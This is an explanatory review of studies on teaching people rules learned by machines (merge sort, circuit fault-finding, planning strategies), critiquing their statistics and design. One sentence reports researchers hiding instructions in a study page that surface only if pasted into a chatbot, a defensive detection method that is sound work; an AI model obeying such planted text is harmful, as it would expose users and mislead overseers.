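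Counting rules or symbols doesn't explain the benefit of clustering very well. "Water or mud" is longer than "water", but it also tells readers that mud would have done as well, which the full explanation of a flower growing in water leaves out. This extra information may have helped more than any simplification did.

Every participant in this trial received some kind of explanation, so the trial has no self-learning group and can't show whether any of the explanations helped or harmed people in Michie's sense. Saribatur and colleagues plan to vary the complexity of the full explanation next, which would come closer to testing whether there is an upper limit and where it lies.

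## Deciding what to teach first

When a program is too long for people to take in at once, a teacher can split it up and teach one part before another. Ai and colleagues tested whether the order matters by teaching people two related skills, merging and sorting.

### A sorting program built on a merging program

To merge two lists that are already in order, you compare their first numbers, move the smaller one to a new list, and repeat. When one list runs out, you add whatever remains of the other. Merge sort puts a jumbled list in order by treating each number as a list of one and merging neighbouring lists until only one is left. The numbers 4, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 1 take three rounds:

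| Round | Lists after the round | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 / 6 / 5 / 2 / 3 / 1 | |
| 1 | 4 6 / 2 5 / 1 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 4 5 6 / 1 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 3 |

The second round compares 4 with 2, 4 with 5, and 6 with 5, then puts the 6 on the end. The list 1 3 is left unmerged until the third round. The whole sort takes nine comparisons, while comparing every number with every other would take 15.

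Ai and colleagues used a learner called Metagol_O to produce a program for this. The original Metagol looks for the shortest program, which may be a slow one. Metagol_O also keeps down the cost of running the program, measured here by the number of comparisons. With clearer variable names, its program is:

```
merger(Start,End) :- parse_exprs(Start,Next), merger_1(Next,End).
merger_1(Start,End) :- compare_nums(Start,Next), merger_1(Next,End).
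merger_1(Start,End) :- compare_nums(Start,Next), drop_bag_remaining(Next,End).

sorter(Start,End) :- merger(Start,Next), sorter(Next,End).
sorter(Start,End) :- recycle_memory(Start,Next), sorter(Next,End).
sorter(Start,End) :- single_expr(Start,Next), single_expr(Next,End).
```

The rules describe an imaginary robot with two bags. It puts one ordered list in each bag (`parse_exprs`), then repeatedly compares a number from each and adds the smaller to a new list (`compare_nums`). When one bag is empty, it adds the remaining numbers from the other (`drop_bag_remaining`). To sort, the robot merges lists two at a time, collects the results for another round (`recycle_memory`), and stops when only one list is left (`single_expr`).

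The researchers defined these five actions, and Metagol_O learned how to combine them. It also invented `merger_1`, the step that repeats the comparisons. When it learned sorting without first learning merging, it needed five rules for `sorter` instead of three.

### Fruits on a balance scale

Adults already know the order of numbers, so the researchers replaced the numbers with fruits of unknown weight. Participants could put any two on a balance scale to see which was heavier. A cartoon robot, Alice, taught merging, in which participants combined two short rows of fruit that were already in order. Another robot, Bob, taught sorting, in which participants ordered a jumbled row of six to ten fruits. Everyone read a note at the start saying that the two tasks were connected.

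The trial had four groups because the researchers varied two things, the order of the tasks and whether participants saw an explanation of merging. The sequences were:

- **Merging first:** merging practice, merging test, sorting practice, sorting test.
- **Sorting first:** sorting practice, merging practice, merging test, sorting test.

In each of six merging practice questions, participants chose between two answers and then found out which was right. The explained groups also saw words and pictures, based on the learned rules, that explained the right and wrong answers step by step. The other groups saw blank boxes. No group received an explanation of sorting, because it would have introduced merging too early to the groups that practiced sorting first. In the four sorting practice questions, participants learned how many comparisons Bob had made and tried to use fewer. In the final test,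 they sorted eight new rows.

Participants first spent eight minutes on a reasoning test, choosing the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of shapes. The researchers used this test because a sorting pre-test would have given everyone practice at sorting beforehand and spoiled the comparison of orders. They recruited 124 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 79 whose reasoning scores were within one standard deviation of the mean (about 49 to 82 per cent). That left 20 people in each of three groups and 19 in the fourth.

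### Scoring a nearly sorted row

If the researchers had marked each row simply right or wrong, one misplaced fruit would have counted the same as a complete jumble. They used Spearman's rank correlation instead, which measures how closely two orders agree:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's position in the answer and its correct position. Suppose someone answers 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5. The 6 is three places too early, and the 3, 4 and 5 are each one place too late, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The score is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66.

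A perfect answer scores 1. Someone who sorts the fruits backwards has still sorted them, so the researchers dropped the minus sign from negative correlations and halved them. A perfectly reversed row, which has a correlation of −1, therefore scores 0.5. Because no score is negative, guessing would average above zero, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for random orders of six to ten fruits.

The score ignores how many comparisons people made, although saving comparisons is the main advantage of merge sort. Someone who weighed every fruit against every other could score 1. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues also had participants sort six items of hidden order by comparing pairs, but participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

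### Merging first led to higher scores

People who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations of merging had no significant effect on either merging or sorting scores. The paper gives the average sorting score for one prominent method in each group and for the group's other methods together, and these figures yield approximate group means:

| | Merging explained | Merging not explained |
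|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Averaged over both columns, the advantage of merging first is about 0.09.

The evidence for this advantage is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. If all 632 test answers are treated as separate observations, the same figures give an F of about 10.6, very close to the published value. But each person gave eight of those answers, and someone who sorts one row well will usually sort the next one well too. If each person's answers had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, F would fall to about 4.3 and p would rise to about 0.04. At a correlation of 0.3, p would be about 0.07. An analysis using one average score per person would show how strong the evidence is.

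Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations wouldn't improve merging, because running the learned rules takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, which puts the rules outside the cognitive window. They count the trial's result as support for this prediction. But with about 40 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People may also need little explanation to merge two short rows that are already in order.

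The explanations did not appear to help people sort, either. Among those who learned merging first, the mean for the group given explanations was 0.08 lower than the other group's, though a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Matching people's steps to known algorithms

The researchers also recorded which fruits people compared, and in what order. They checked each record against the steps of 24 sorting algorithms, which were variants and combinations of merge sort and four other basic methods. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Insertion sort builds up a sorted row one item at a time. Dictionary sort does the same, but finds each item's place by repeatedly halving the part of the row left to search. Quick sort picks one item, divides the others into lighter and heavier groups, and repeats this within each group.

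To match a person's record to an algorithm, the researchers first used a chi-squared test to check whether the two had compared largely the same pairs, then a rank correlation to check whether they had compared the shared pairs in a similar order. In the researchers' example, a person sorts 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 with the same nine comparisons as merge sort but compares 3 with 1 earlier than the algorithm does. The rank correlation is 0.9, so the record counts as merge sort.

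This example contains a small mistake. It counts 21 possible pairs among six numbers, but six of those pair a number with itself. Neither a person nor an algorithm would make those comparisons, so counting them makes the two records look more alike. With the correct 15 pairs, the chi-squared value falls from 14.3 to about 8.7. The records still clearly match, but the mistake could turn borderline cases into matches.

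A more serious problem is that the five basic methods don't include selection sort, which finds the smallest item, then the next smallest, and so on. It was the most common method among the 150 people in the trial by Thompson and colleagues who sorted without learning from anyone else. Comparing one fruit with all the others to find the lightest is much like the first stage of quick sort, so some of the apparent quick sort may have been selection sort.

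The table shows the method whose use grew most in each group between the practice questions and the final test:

| Group | Method | People who used it in practice | People who used it in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, explained | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, not explained | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, explained | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
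| Sorting first, not explained | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

All these increases were statistically significant except the one for dictionary sort. But the researchers counted anyone who used a method at least once, and people had four questions in practice and eight in the test, so more people would have used each method in the test even if nobody had changed their habits. If everyone had the same chance of using quick sort on every question, 7 users in four questions would become about 12 in eight, and the researchers found 13. As a share of all answers, quick sort rose only from 18 to 24 per cent.

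The increase in merge sort is harder to dismiss. By the same reasoning, the number of users would have risen from 2 to about 4, but it rose to 9, and merge sort's share of answers rose from 2.5 to 10 per cent. Even so, people can find efficient methods without any teaching. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd asked 123 children aged four to ten to sort six cartoon rabbits by height while the rabbits were hidden behind a wall. In 34 per cent of the analysed trials, the children's comparisons contained the pattern of a known sorting algorithm.

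Ai and colleagues also report that, in the group that learned merging first with explanations, answers that matched quick sort averaged 0.83 and other answers 0.73. This doesn't show that quick sort caused the higher scores, because people chose their own methods, and those who chose quick sort may have been better at the task anyway. The matching adds to the problem, since someone who started quick sort and lost track would probably score low and leave a record that matched nothing. The difference is also statistically weak. The reported p-value of 0.043 fits a one-sided test that treats every answer as independent, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

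### Does merging make sorting shorter to learn?

Ai and colleagues think merging first helped because a concept that people already know shortens the definition of the next one. They measure the saving by multiplying the number of rules by the natural logarithm of the number of predicates. After learning merging, `sorter` takes three rules, and there are eight predicates: the five supplied actions, `merger`, `merger_1` and `sorter` itself. Without merging, it takes five rules and six predicates. The comparison is

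```
3 × ln 8 ≈ 6.2   <   5 × ln 6 ≈ 9.0
```

These figures are logarithms, so a small difference between them means a large difference in the size of the search. Metagol_O had two templates with two conditions each, so the earlier formula gives at most (2 × 8³)³, or about 1.1 billion, three-rule programs. For the five-rule version, it gives at most (2 × 6³)⁵, or about 15 trillion.

The inequality omits the work of learning to merge, which takes three more rules. Teaching the program in two parts therefore makes it longer, with six rules instead of five. But the search for merging covers only about 320 million candidates, so the two searches together cover about 1.4 billion, roughly a ten-thousandth of 15 trillion. The total is so much smaller because splitting a long search into two shorter ones makes their sizes add instead of multiply.

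This is a good argument about a machine's search, but the trial gives little reason to think it explains the people's scores. The inequality compares two ways of learning merge sort, and merge sort accounted for only about 6 per cent of test answers in the merging-first groups and 4 per cent in the sorting-first groups. The group that learned merging first with explanations should have been best prepared to build on merging, yet only 2.5 per cent of its test answers matched merge sort. Some of the unmatched answers may have been failed attempts at merge sort, but its recorded use is far too low to produce a difference of 0.09 between the two orders.

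A simpler explanation is that the merging-first groups practised sorting just before the final test. The sorting-first groups answered eleven merging questions in between, so they had more time to forget what they had practised and perhaps to tire of the task. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out such effects, but argue that the changes in method reflect more than better or worse recall. However, the sorting-first groups changed methods too, and the largest increase in the use of any method was for insertion sort, in the group that learned sorting first without explanations.

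Adding another group could help distinguish between the two explanations. Its members would spend as long on an unrelated task as the others spent on merging, then practise sorting and take the test, so their gap before the test would be as short as the merging-first groups'. If the merging-first groups still did better, the gap couldn't be the reason. The unrelated task should also use the balance scale so that everyone is equally familiar with it.

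Research outside ultra-strong machine learning makes the idea behind the inequality more plausible. According to *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people interpret the same evidence differently depending on the order in which they see it. A model that stores and reuses concepts reproduces this effect, including cases where an early lesson misleads people. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had 60 people build geometric patterns and let them save any part to reuse in later ones. People tended to save parts that would be useful in later patterns, not only those that would have shortened their earlier work.

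These participants decided for themselves what to save, and the experiments didn't compare two orders of the same tasks. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) predicts that people who encounter the basic parts early will learn later sequences more efficiently, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Is a new method an improvement?

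In slides about the trial, Ai and colleagues link ultra-strong machine learning to "human behavioural change". They conclude that teaching in stages and giving explanations had the potential to meet the standard. The group that learned merging first with explanations appeared to take up a new method, but it scored no higher than the group that learned merging first without them. Whether this could meet Michie's standard depends on what counts as performance.

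On a strict reading, the increased use of merge sort doesn't meet Michie's criterion, because people who sort no more accurately with a new method have changed their behaviour without improving. The advantage of teaching merging first doesn't meet it either, because the groups given no explanations saw nothing that a machine had learned. For the same reason, the increased use of merge sort doesn't count as machine teaching.

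The case for a more generous answer is that accuracy was too narrow a measure. Sorting ten fruits by the merge sort described above never takes more than 27 comparisons, but insertion sort can need 45. Someone who sorts the same row correctly with far fewer weighings has improved in a way that matters for long lists, but the rank correlation doesn't measure this. People's methods can also show learning before their results improve. Yang and colleagues point out that children sometimes followed a systematic strategy even when their final order was wrong.

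The generous answer is reasonable only if the new method improves a measure the researchers chose in advance, such as the number of comparisons per correctly sorted row. Otherwise almost any change could count as success. Ai and colleagues asked people to use fewer comparisons during practice and recorded every comparison they made, so they could check whether the groups given explanations needed fewer in the final test than the groups without them.

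## Letting language models write the explanations

For the Island Game and the fruit-sorting trial, the researchers hand-wrote short captions with gaps for details such as resource names, then filled the gaps by running the learned program. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, first posted in September 2025, Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton had language models write the explanations instead and tested the results on people. They called the system LENS in an earlier version of the paper but dropped the name in the latest version, which states the outcome in its subtitle, "LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice".

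### Finding a fault by halving the suspects

The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Power flows from a battery through the gates to a lightbulb, and a single faulty gate puts the bulb out. To test a point in the circuit, you connect an extra power supply there and see whether the bulb comes on. This small circuit comes from the paper's appendix, with numbers for the gates and letters for the test points:

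```
           +-- gate 1 --A--+              +-- gate 4 --D--+
battery ---+               +-- gate 3 --C-+               +--- bulb
           +-- gate 2 --B--+              +-- gate 5 --E--+
```

If you test C and the bulb lights, gates 4 and 5 must be working, so the fault is in gate 1, 2 or 3. If the bulb stays dark, the fault is in gate 4 or 5. A test at D is less useful. The bulb also needs power from gate 5, so it lights only if gate 4 is faulty, and if it stays dark, the fault could be in any of the other four gates.

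The usual measure of a test's value is the information it is expected to provide, in bits. If all suspects are equally likely and the smaller group contains a fraction p of them, the expected information is

```
H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)
```

With six suspects, this gives:

| Split | Calculation | Information | Average number of tests to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | H(1/2) | 1 bit | 2.67 |
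| 2 and 4 | H(1/3) | 0.92 bits | 2.67 |
| 1 and 5 | H(1/6) | 0.65 bits | 3 |

The last column assumes that later tests can split the remaining suspects in any way. If so, starting with a 2 and 4 split takes no more tests on average than starting with an even split, although it provides 8 per cent less information. Information gained therefore slightly underrates the 2 and 4 split, but it correctly ranks the 1 and 5 split as the worst.

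In the five-gate circuit, a test at C gives 0.97 bits of information on average, and a test at any other point gives 0.72. Active learning is the machine-learning term for choosing the most informative example or test.

### Five steps for the learner

The ILP system Hopper learned the strategy as a logic program. Hopper can learn rules that take other rules as input, for example a rule that applies some predicate to every gate in a list. It learned five predicates in sequence, each from a single circuit:

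1. `exclusively_powers` holds if every path from one gate to the bulb passes through another.
2. `partition` uses this to divide the gates into those that reach the bulb only through the test point and all the others.
3. `partition_sizes` counts the gates in each group.
4. `optimal_partition_sizes` finds the most even split.
5. `optimal_test` finds the test point that produces it.

The paper describes these predicates as invented, but the researchers chose their names, their order and the few primitives that Hopper could use for each. One primitive, `larger_min_size`, compares two splits and keeps the one whose smaller group is larger. That is most of the idea behind choosing a balanced test, so Hopper had little left to discover in the last two steps, though the first required more learning.

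### From program to plain English

Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder V2 15B, each described Hopper's programs in simple English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined their descriptions into an explanation for each of three lessons. The lessons covered how to find the gates that power only one bulb, divide the gates into two groups after a test, and choose the best test.

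The researchers asked the model for a clear, concise explanation that someone with no knowledge of programming could follow. They also told it to make up a new name for every relevant predicate and to avoid analogies and comparisons. The ban on analogies is a little odd, since the trial later tested whether people could apply the strategy to water pipes.

DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini then scored the explanations from 1 to 10. The first two had written some of the explanations themselves, so the researchers included o3-mini, which had written none. The researchers gave the judges an expert's short explanation for reference and asked them to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

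The judges rated explanations higher when the reasoning model worked from the coding models' descriptions than when it worked directly from the program, especially if the program's predicates had meaningless names. Using two coding models was better than using one. The judges also preferred the pipeline's text to the hand-made captions from the earlier trials, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. This comparison put the captions at a disadvantage, because they had accompanied pictures of game positions or fruit and the judges apparently saw only the words. With the pictures, the Island Game captions had helped people learn to win in two moves.

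High marks didn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one case DeepSeek R1, working without Hopper's program, recommended following the path from the battery to the bulb and choosing the test point that divides the gates on that path most evenly. On the path through gates 1, 3 and 4 of the five-gate circuit, point A has one gate before it and two after, and point C has two before and one after, so this method rates them equally. But a test at A can only show whether gate 1 is faulty, while a test at C splits the five suspect gates into groups of three and two. The judges gave this explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10, with the 8 coming from DeepSeek R1 itself.

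The researchers therefore read the top quarter of the explanations themselves and put correctness ahead of scores. For the lesson on dividing the gates, they rejected other high-scoring explanations because those ignored the structure of the circuit.

Even the text they chose for that lesson seems to get the direction of the current wrong. In the experts' version, the first group contains the gates before the test point, whose outgoing cables all eventually lead to it, while in the pipeline's version it contains the gates after the test point, which rely solely on it for power. Both descriptions produce the same two groups if the gates form a single line, but they may not in a branching circuit. For example, a test at A separates gate 1 from the others, but no gate relies solely on A, because gate 3 also gets power from gate 2. Anyone who took the pipeline's text literally would conclude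 that testing A is useless.

### No clear advantage over learning alone

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and left out six who averaged more than two minutes per question. Of the 144 who remained, 40 were in the self-learning group, 62 read the pipeline's explanations, and 42 read the experts' short ones. All three groups worked through the same lessons and got visual feedback on their answers. The two groups with explanations also saw highlights on the diagrams, based on results from the learned program. To catch people using a chatbot, the researchers hid instructions in the page that would appear only if someone copied its contents into a chatbot.

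The test had five questions on circuits, five on finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five on finding a number in an ordered list. Each question asked what to check first. The water pipes have the same structure as the circuits, and an ordered list corresponds to a single line of gates, so the last ten questions measured whether people could transfer the strategy.

A participant's score on a question was the information provided by their chosen test, divided by the most that any available test could provide. If the five-gate circuit were a question, testing C would score 1 and testing any other point would score 0.74, so random guessing would average 0.79. A high average therefore doesn't show that people have learned the strategy, and only the differences between groups are informative.

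In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With groups of this size, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the chemistry trial, which was about one standard deviation, but it could have missed a modest benefit. The list questions may also have left little room for improvement, since many people know from guessing games to start in the middle.

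The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people with the highest initial scores. On circuits, those who had read the experts' explanations did 1.08 standard deviations better than the self-learning group (p = 0.046) and 0.97 better than the pipeline group (p = 0.038). The pipeline group did not differ significantly from the self-learning group (p = 0.75).

This exploratory result justifies another trial but is not a firm finding. If the 56 people were spread evenly, only about 16 were in the self-learning group and 16 in the expert group. The "initial" score was also apparently the score on the first test question, which came after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who counted as a strong starter. When the researchers divided people further by reading time, the experts' text seemed to help slower readers on lists but quicker readers on the harder water-pipe questions,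 a pattern that is hard to explain except by chance.

### Eight times as many words

The researchers suggest that the pipeline's explanations were too long and detailed for a fairly simple problem. In the lesson on choosing a test, the experts' explanation has 38 words and ends with the advice to choose the test "for which the smaller group is largest". The pipeline's has about 320 words, and its readers have to learn what a Test Point Evaluator, a Circuit Divider, a Group Size Calculator and an Optimal Test Finder are before learning how to use them to reach the same choice.

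The instruction to name every predicate partly caused this. The names are meaningful, but in the earlier experiments on explanations, new concepts slowed readers down more than extra length did. Three of the four names here refer to steps that most people could carry out without naming them.

The researchers relate the result to the cognitive window, but its two formulas can't explain a difference between these texts, because both texts describe the same program. A theory that covers this trial would need a measure of the explanation itself.

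Length may not be the cause, either. The texts also differed in layout and, it seems, in accuracy, because of the mistake about the direction of the current. Adding a group that read a correct 40-word explanation by a language model would separate length from authorship. Adding a group that read placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, would show whether the pipeline's readers had learned anything from the text beyond what they learned from the practice questions and highlights. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a study with such a group, in which people practised two chess tactics, forks and pins, with useful explanations, placebo explanations or none. The researchers wrote those explanations themselves.

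### Why model judges liked the longer text

The judges had instructions to consider depth and level of detail, so their preference for fuller explanations isn't surprising. They also saw the writers' instructions, which included a request for concision, but a 320-word text could still get a high mark. Language models may also favour longer texts in general. According to research cited in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), GPT-4 tends to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality.

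A model's scores may also be too similar to be of much use. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model judge compared teaching activities from several AI systems. The largest gap between systems was less than 7 per cent of the scale, and on several criteria every system scored close to the maximum. The study concluded that the judge was less discerning than expert teachers.

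One response is to look for model judges that agree with people. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), the marks language models gave to tutoring responses had a correlation of 0.71 with those given by eight people who had tutored mathematics. Agreement was closest on whether a response sounded caring (0.79) and weaker on whether it was useful (0.54). But even perfect agreement would show only that a model can reproduce tutors' opinions of a text, and a large trial from 2026 suggests that those opinions may not predict learning.

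### Newer models can teach, but nobody has repeated the trial

DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. A newer model would probably not confuse the gates before a test point with the gates after it, and it could easily write a two-sentence explanation if asked. But better models wouldn't fix the selection process. If the judges favor detail, the pipeline will tend to reject a short explanation even when a model writes one.

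No trial published by December 2026 seems to have used a newer model to explain a machine-learned rule and then tested people without help. The closest large trial taught material for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American graduate school admissions test. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,383 people who spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Participants took one test beforehand and another afterwards, without help and with new questions. The 13 AI tutors ranged from GPT-5.5 Pro to small models that anyone can download.

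People with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI-tutored group's average gain was 0.6 points below that of people with human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above. The results for AI and human tutors met the researchers' definition of equivalence for the mathematical and verbal sections combined and for the mathematical section, but not for the verbal section.

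Northcutt and colleagues also asked 51 expert tutors to compare lesson plans and practice problems written by different models, and they checked tutoring transcripts for six signs of good teaching. Some models that ranked low on these measures still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest model in the trial, was one of six models that individually met the definition of equivalence. Experts' ratings of teaching materials can thus also be a poor guide to how much people learn, so the gap between ratings and learning in the circuit trial may not be limited to model judges.

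The GRE trial is good evidence that current models can teach, but it isn't a test of ultra-strong learning. The tutors taught existing knowledge of mathematics and English, not a rule that a machine had learned from data. The trial also had no group that practised GRE questions without a tutor, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The tutors could answer questions and respond to each student's mistakes, whereas everyone in the pipeline group read the same fixed text. Conversation could make a long explanation easier to manage, since a student who has understood the main point can move on.

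*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three set-ups that used the same underlying model: ordinary chat, chat with a teacher's persona, and a structured learning environment. After adjustment for starting scores, people who learned in the structured environment scored about 4.5 points higher on the final test than people who used ordinary chat. The teacher's persona brought no detectable benefit over ordinary chat, which suggests that telling a model to behave like a teacher may not be enough. A later test of the people who returned was inconclusive about whether the structured environment's advantage lasted.

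Trials that measure learning are still rare. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Seventy-six offered some evidence that the teaching was good, but only ten measured how much people learned, and only one of those ten measured whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies had different aims, such as building simulated students, so they shouldn't be counted as failures. But because so few studies measure learning, researchers usually choose between explanations without knowing which one people learn more from.

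### Who deserves the credit?

If a larger trial confirmed that the experts' short explanations help people and the pipeline's don't, it would be unclear whether Hopper had met Michie's criterion. The definition in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* requires people to study a machine's output. On a strict reading, Hopper would fail because experts wrote the explanations that helped, and the pipeline would fail because its explanations didn't help. The Island Game would also fail, because researchers wrote its captions. The chemistry trial would still meet the criterion, since its students read Metagol's rules directly.

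The strict reading is too strict when a person only translates the program into words. The translator of a textbook doesn't get credit for its theorems. However, an expert who explains a program can also add things she already knew, and her readers can't tell which parts came from the program.

In the circuit trial, the experts arguably deserve the credit for the advice on choosing a test. Halving the number of suspects is a familiar way to find a fault, and the researchers had built the preference for balanced groups into one of Hopper's primitives. An expert could have written the 38 words of advice without seeing the program. Hopper arguably deserves more credit for the method for dividing the gates in a branching circuit. DeepSeek R1 got this method wrong when it worked without the program, so the program contained something that the language model had failed to supply.

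If the pipeline's text had worked, it would have been hard to tell whether Hopper's program or the language model's own knowledge was responsible, the same problem as with the experts. The text on choosing a test ends by comparing the strategy to binary search, the standard method of finding an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving it. The instructions had forbidden comparisons, and this one came from the language model's general knowledge, not from Hopper's program. A model trained on a lot of text about fault finding might generate useful explanations of it whatever program it receives.

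Researchers could settle the question by having the same author write two explanations, one with the learned program and one without, and testing both on people. Ai and her co-authors generated such pairs for the judges to mark, but did not show participants the explanations written without the program. Any extra improvement from the explanation written with the program would be the learner's contribution, whether the author was an expert or a language model. That contribution would probably be small for a strategy as familiar as halving the suspects, but it could be much larger if the machine had found a rule the author didn't know.

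## Teaching people planning rules found by a machine

Falk Lieder and his colleagues, many of them at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, study problems where many people plan badly, so there is more for a machine to teach than there was in the circuit trial. They compute a good planning strategy, teach it to people, and measure whether those people then plan better. They mostly do not use Michie's term, "ultra-strong machine learning", for this work.

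### A puzzle that makes planning visible

The group's main puzzle turns planning, which usually happens unseen in the head, into a series of clicks that can be observed. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the player moves a spider through a web. In another version, a monkey climbs a tree with three branches. Each branch has two locations in a row and then forks to two end points, which makes 12 locations and six routes in total.

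Every location hides a reward, which may be negative. In the most common version, rewards are ±2 or ±4 points at the first step, ±4 or ±8 at the second and ±24 or ±48 at the third, with positive and negative values equally likely. Before moving, the player can reveal any location's reward by clicking on it, for a fee of one point. The score is the total along the chosen route minus the fees.

The researchers treat each click as one step of planning. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* calls a person's click "an indication that they just performed the corresponding planning operation". This is reasonable, but people can also think without clicking, for example by going over numbers they have already revealed. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such steps.

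### Computing the best order of clicks

To find the best strategy, a program treats planning itself as a game. Its positions are states of knowledge, and its moves are clicks, plus the decision to stop and take the best route found so far. Each of the 12 locations is either hidden or shows one of four values, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, states of knowledge. The program starts from fully revealed maps, where only the choice of route is left, and works backwards. For each state b and click c it calculates

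```
Q(b, c) = average over possible results of [ best Q available afterwards ] − fee
```

A much smaller map shows how this works. Suppose there are only two routes, each with a single reward at its end, A or B. Each reward is −48, −24, +24 or +48 with equal probability, and a click costs 1. The player has just revealed A:

| A shows | Average if the player moves now | Average if the player reveals B first | Better choice |
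|---|---|---|---|
| +48 | 48 | 48 − 1 = 47 | Move to A |
| +24 | 24 | 30 − 1 = 29 | Reveal B |
| −24 | 0 (by moving to B) | 6 − 1 = 5 | Reveal B |
| −48 | 0 (by moving to B) | 0 − 1 = −1 | Move to B |

In the last row, the player should go to B without paying to look, because nothing there can be worse than −48. Averaging the better choices gives (48 + 29 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 20.5, so the first click is worth 20.5 − 1 = 19.5 points. Moving without looking is worth 0 on average. If each route also had a first stop worth −4, −2, 2 or 4 points, revealing one of those stops and then choosing a route would gain only half a point.

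The best strategy for the full map also starts at the far end. It reveals end points until it finds a +48, then goes there without checking the stops on the way. If it never finds one, it takes the best end point, working backwards from them only to break ties. It averages 39.97 points a round.

### From a table of values to two questions

The output of this calculation is a value for every click in every state, which nobody could read as a strategy. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, wrote a program called AI-Interpret to turn it into rules:

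1. The computed strategy plays 64 rounds, and the program records every click.
2. The program describes each click by which of 14,206 conditions it satisfies, such as being on the highest level among the hidden locations. The researchers supplied the basic vocabulary for these conditions.
3. It groups similar clicks together and looks for a short logical rule that accounts for all of them.
4. If it finds no rule, or only rules that earn less than about 70 per cent of the original strategy's score, it discards the group that is hardest to describe and tries again.

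Discarding awkward cases made AI-Interpret much more reliable. It found a rule in all 120 runs, ten on each of 12 test problems, while the method it was based on found one in only 26.

The researchers then translated the rules by hand into flowcharts. For the map with the largest rewards at the end, the player thinks of a location and answers two questions. Was the last value revealed a 48? Is this location on the highest level that still has hidden rewards? The player should click on the location only if the first answer is no and the second is yes.

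In the small map, someone who reveals end points until a +48 appears wastes a point whenever A shows −48, averaging 19.25 instead of 19.5. The loss is similarly small on the full map, where the flowchart averages 39.17 and the computed strategy 39.97. On a map where rewards have the same range at every step, the best strategy is more complicated, and the flowchart scores about a quarter less (7.03 against 9.33). The flowchart is therefore a separate, simpler strategy rather than an exact account of the computed one. As with a logic program, people read the complete procedure.

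### Helping people while the rule is in view

Skirzyński and colleagues tested three flowcharts on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. One group played ten rounds with a flowchart, and the other played ten without one. The scores exclude luck from unrevealed rewards.

| Where rewards vary most | People without / with flowchart | Median score without | Median score with | Average of computed strategy |
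|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 78 / 79 | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.97 |
| First step | 70 / 76 | 22.85 | 24.45 | 30.14 |
| Same at every step | 60 / 59 | 4.00 | 6.20 | 9.33 |

The first and third differences were statistically significant, but the second was not (p = 0.14). When the first step matters most, people already do well with their habit of checking nearby rewards first, so a flowchart can help them less.

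These trials used an explicit program but didn't test what people had learned from it, because the flowchart (or, in the third trial, its questions) stayed on the screen. The two groups also had different incentives, since the researchers paid the flowchart group for following the flowchart and the other group for scoring well.

A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared flowcharts with feedback on whether the player's first move had been right. Median scores were 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback, and Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts beat conventional training. But the flowchart group had the strategy in front of them, while the feedback group was still trying to work it out. To compare the two as teaching methods, the researchers would have had to retest everyone without flowcharts or feedback.

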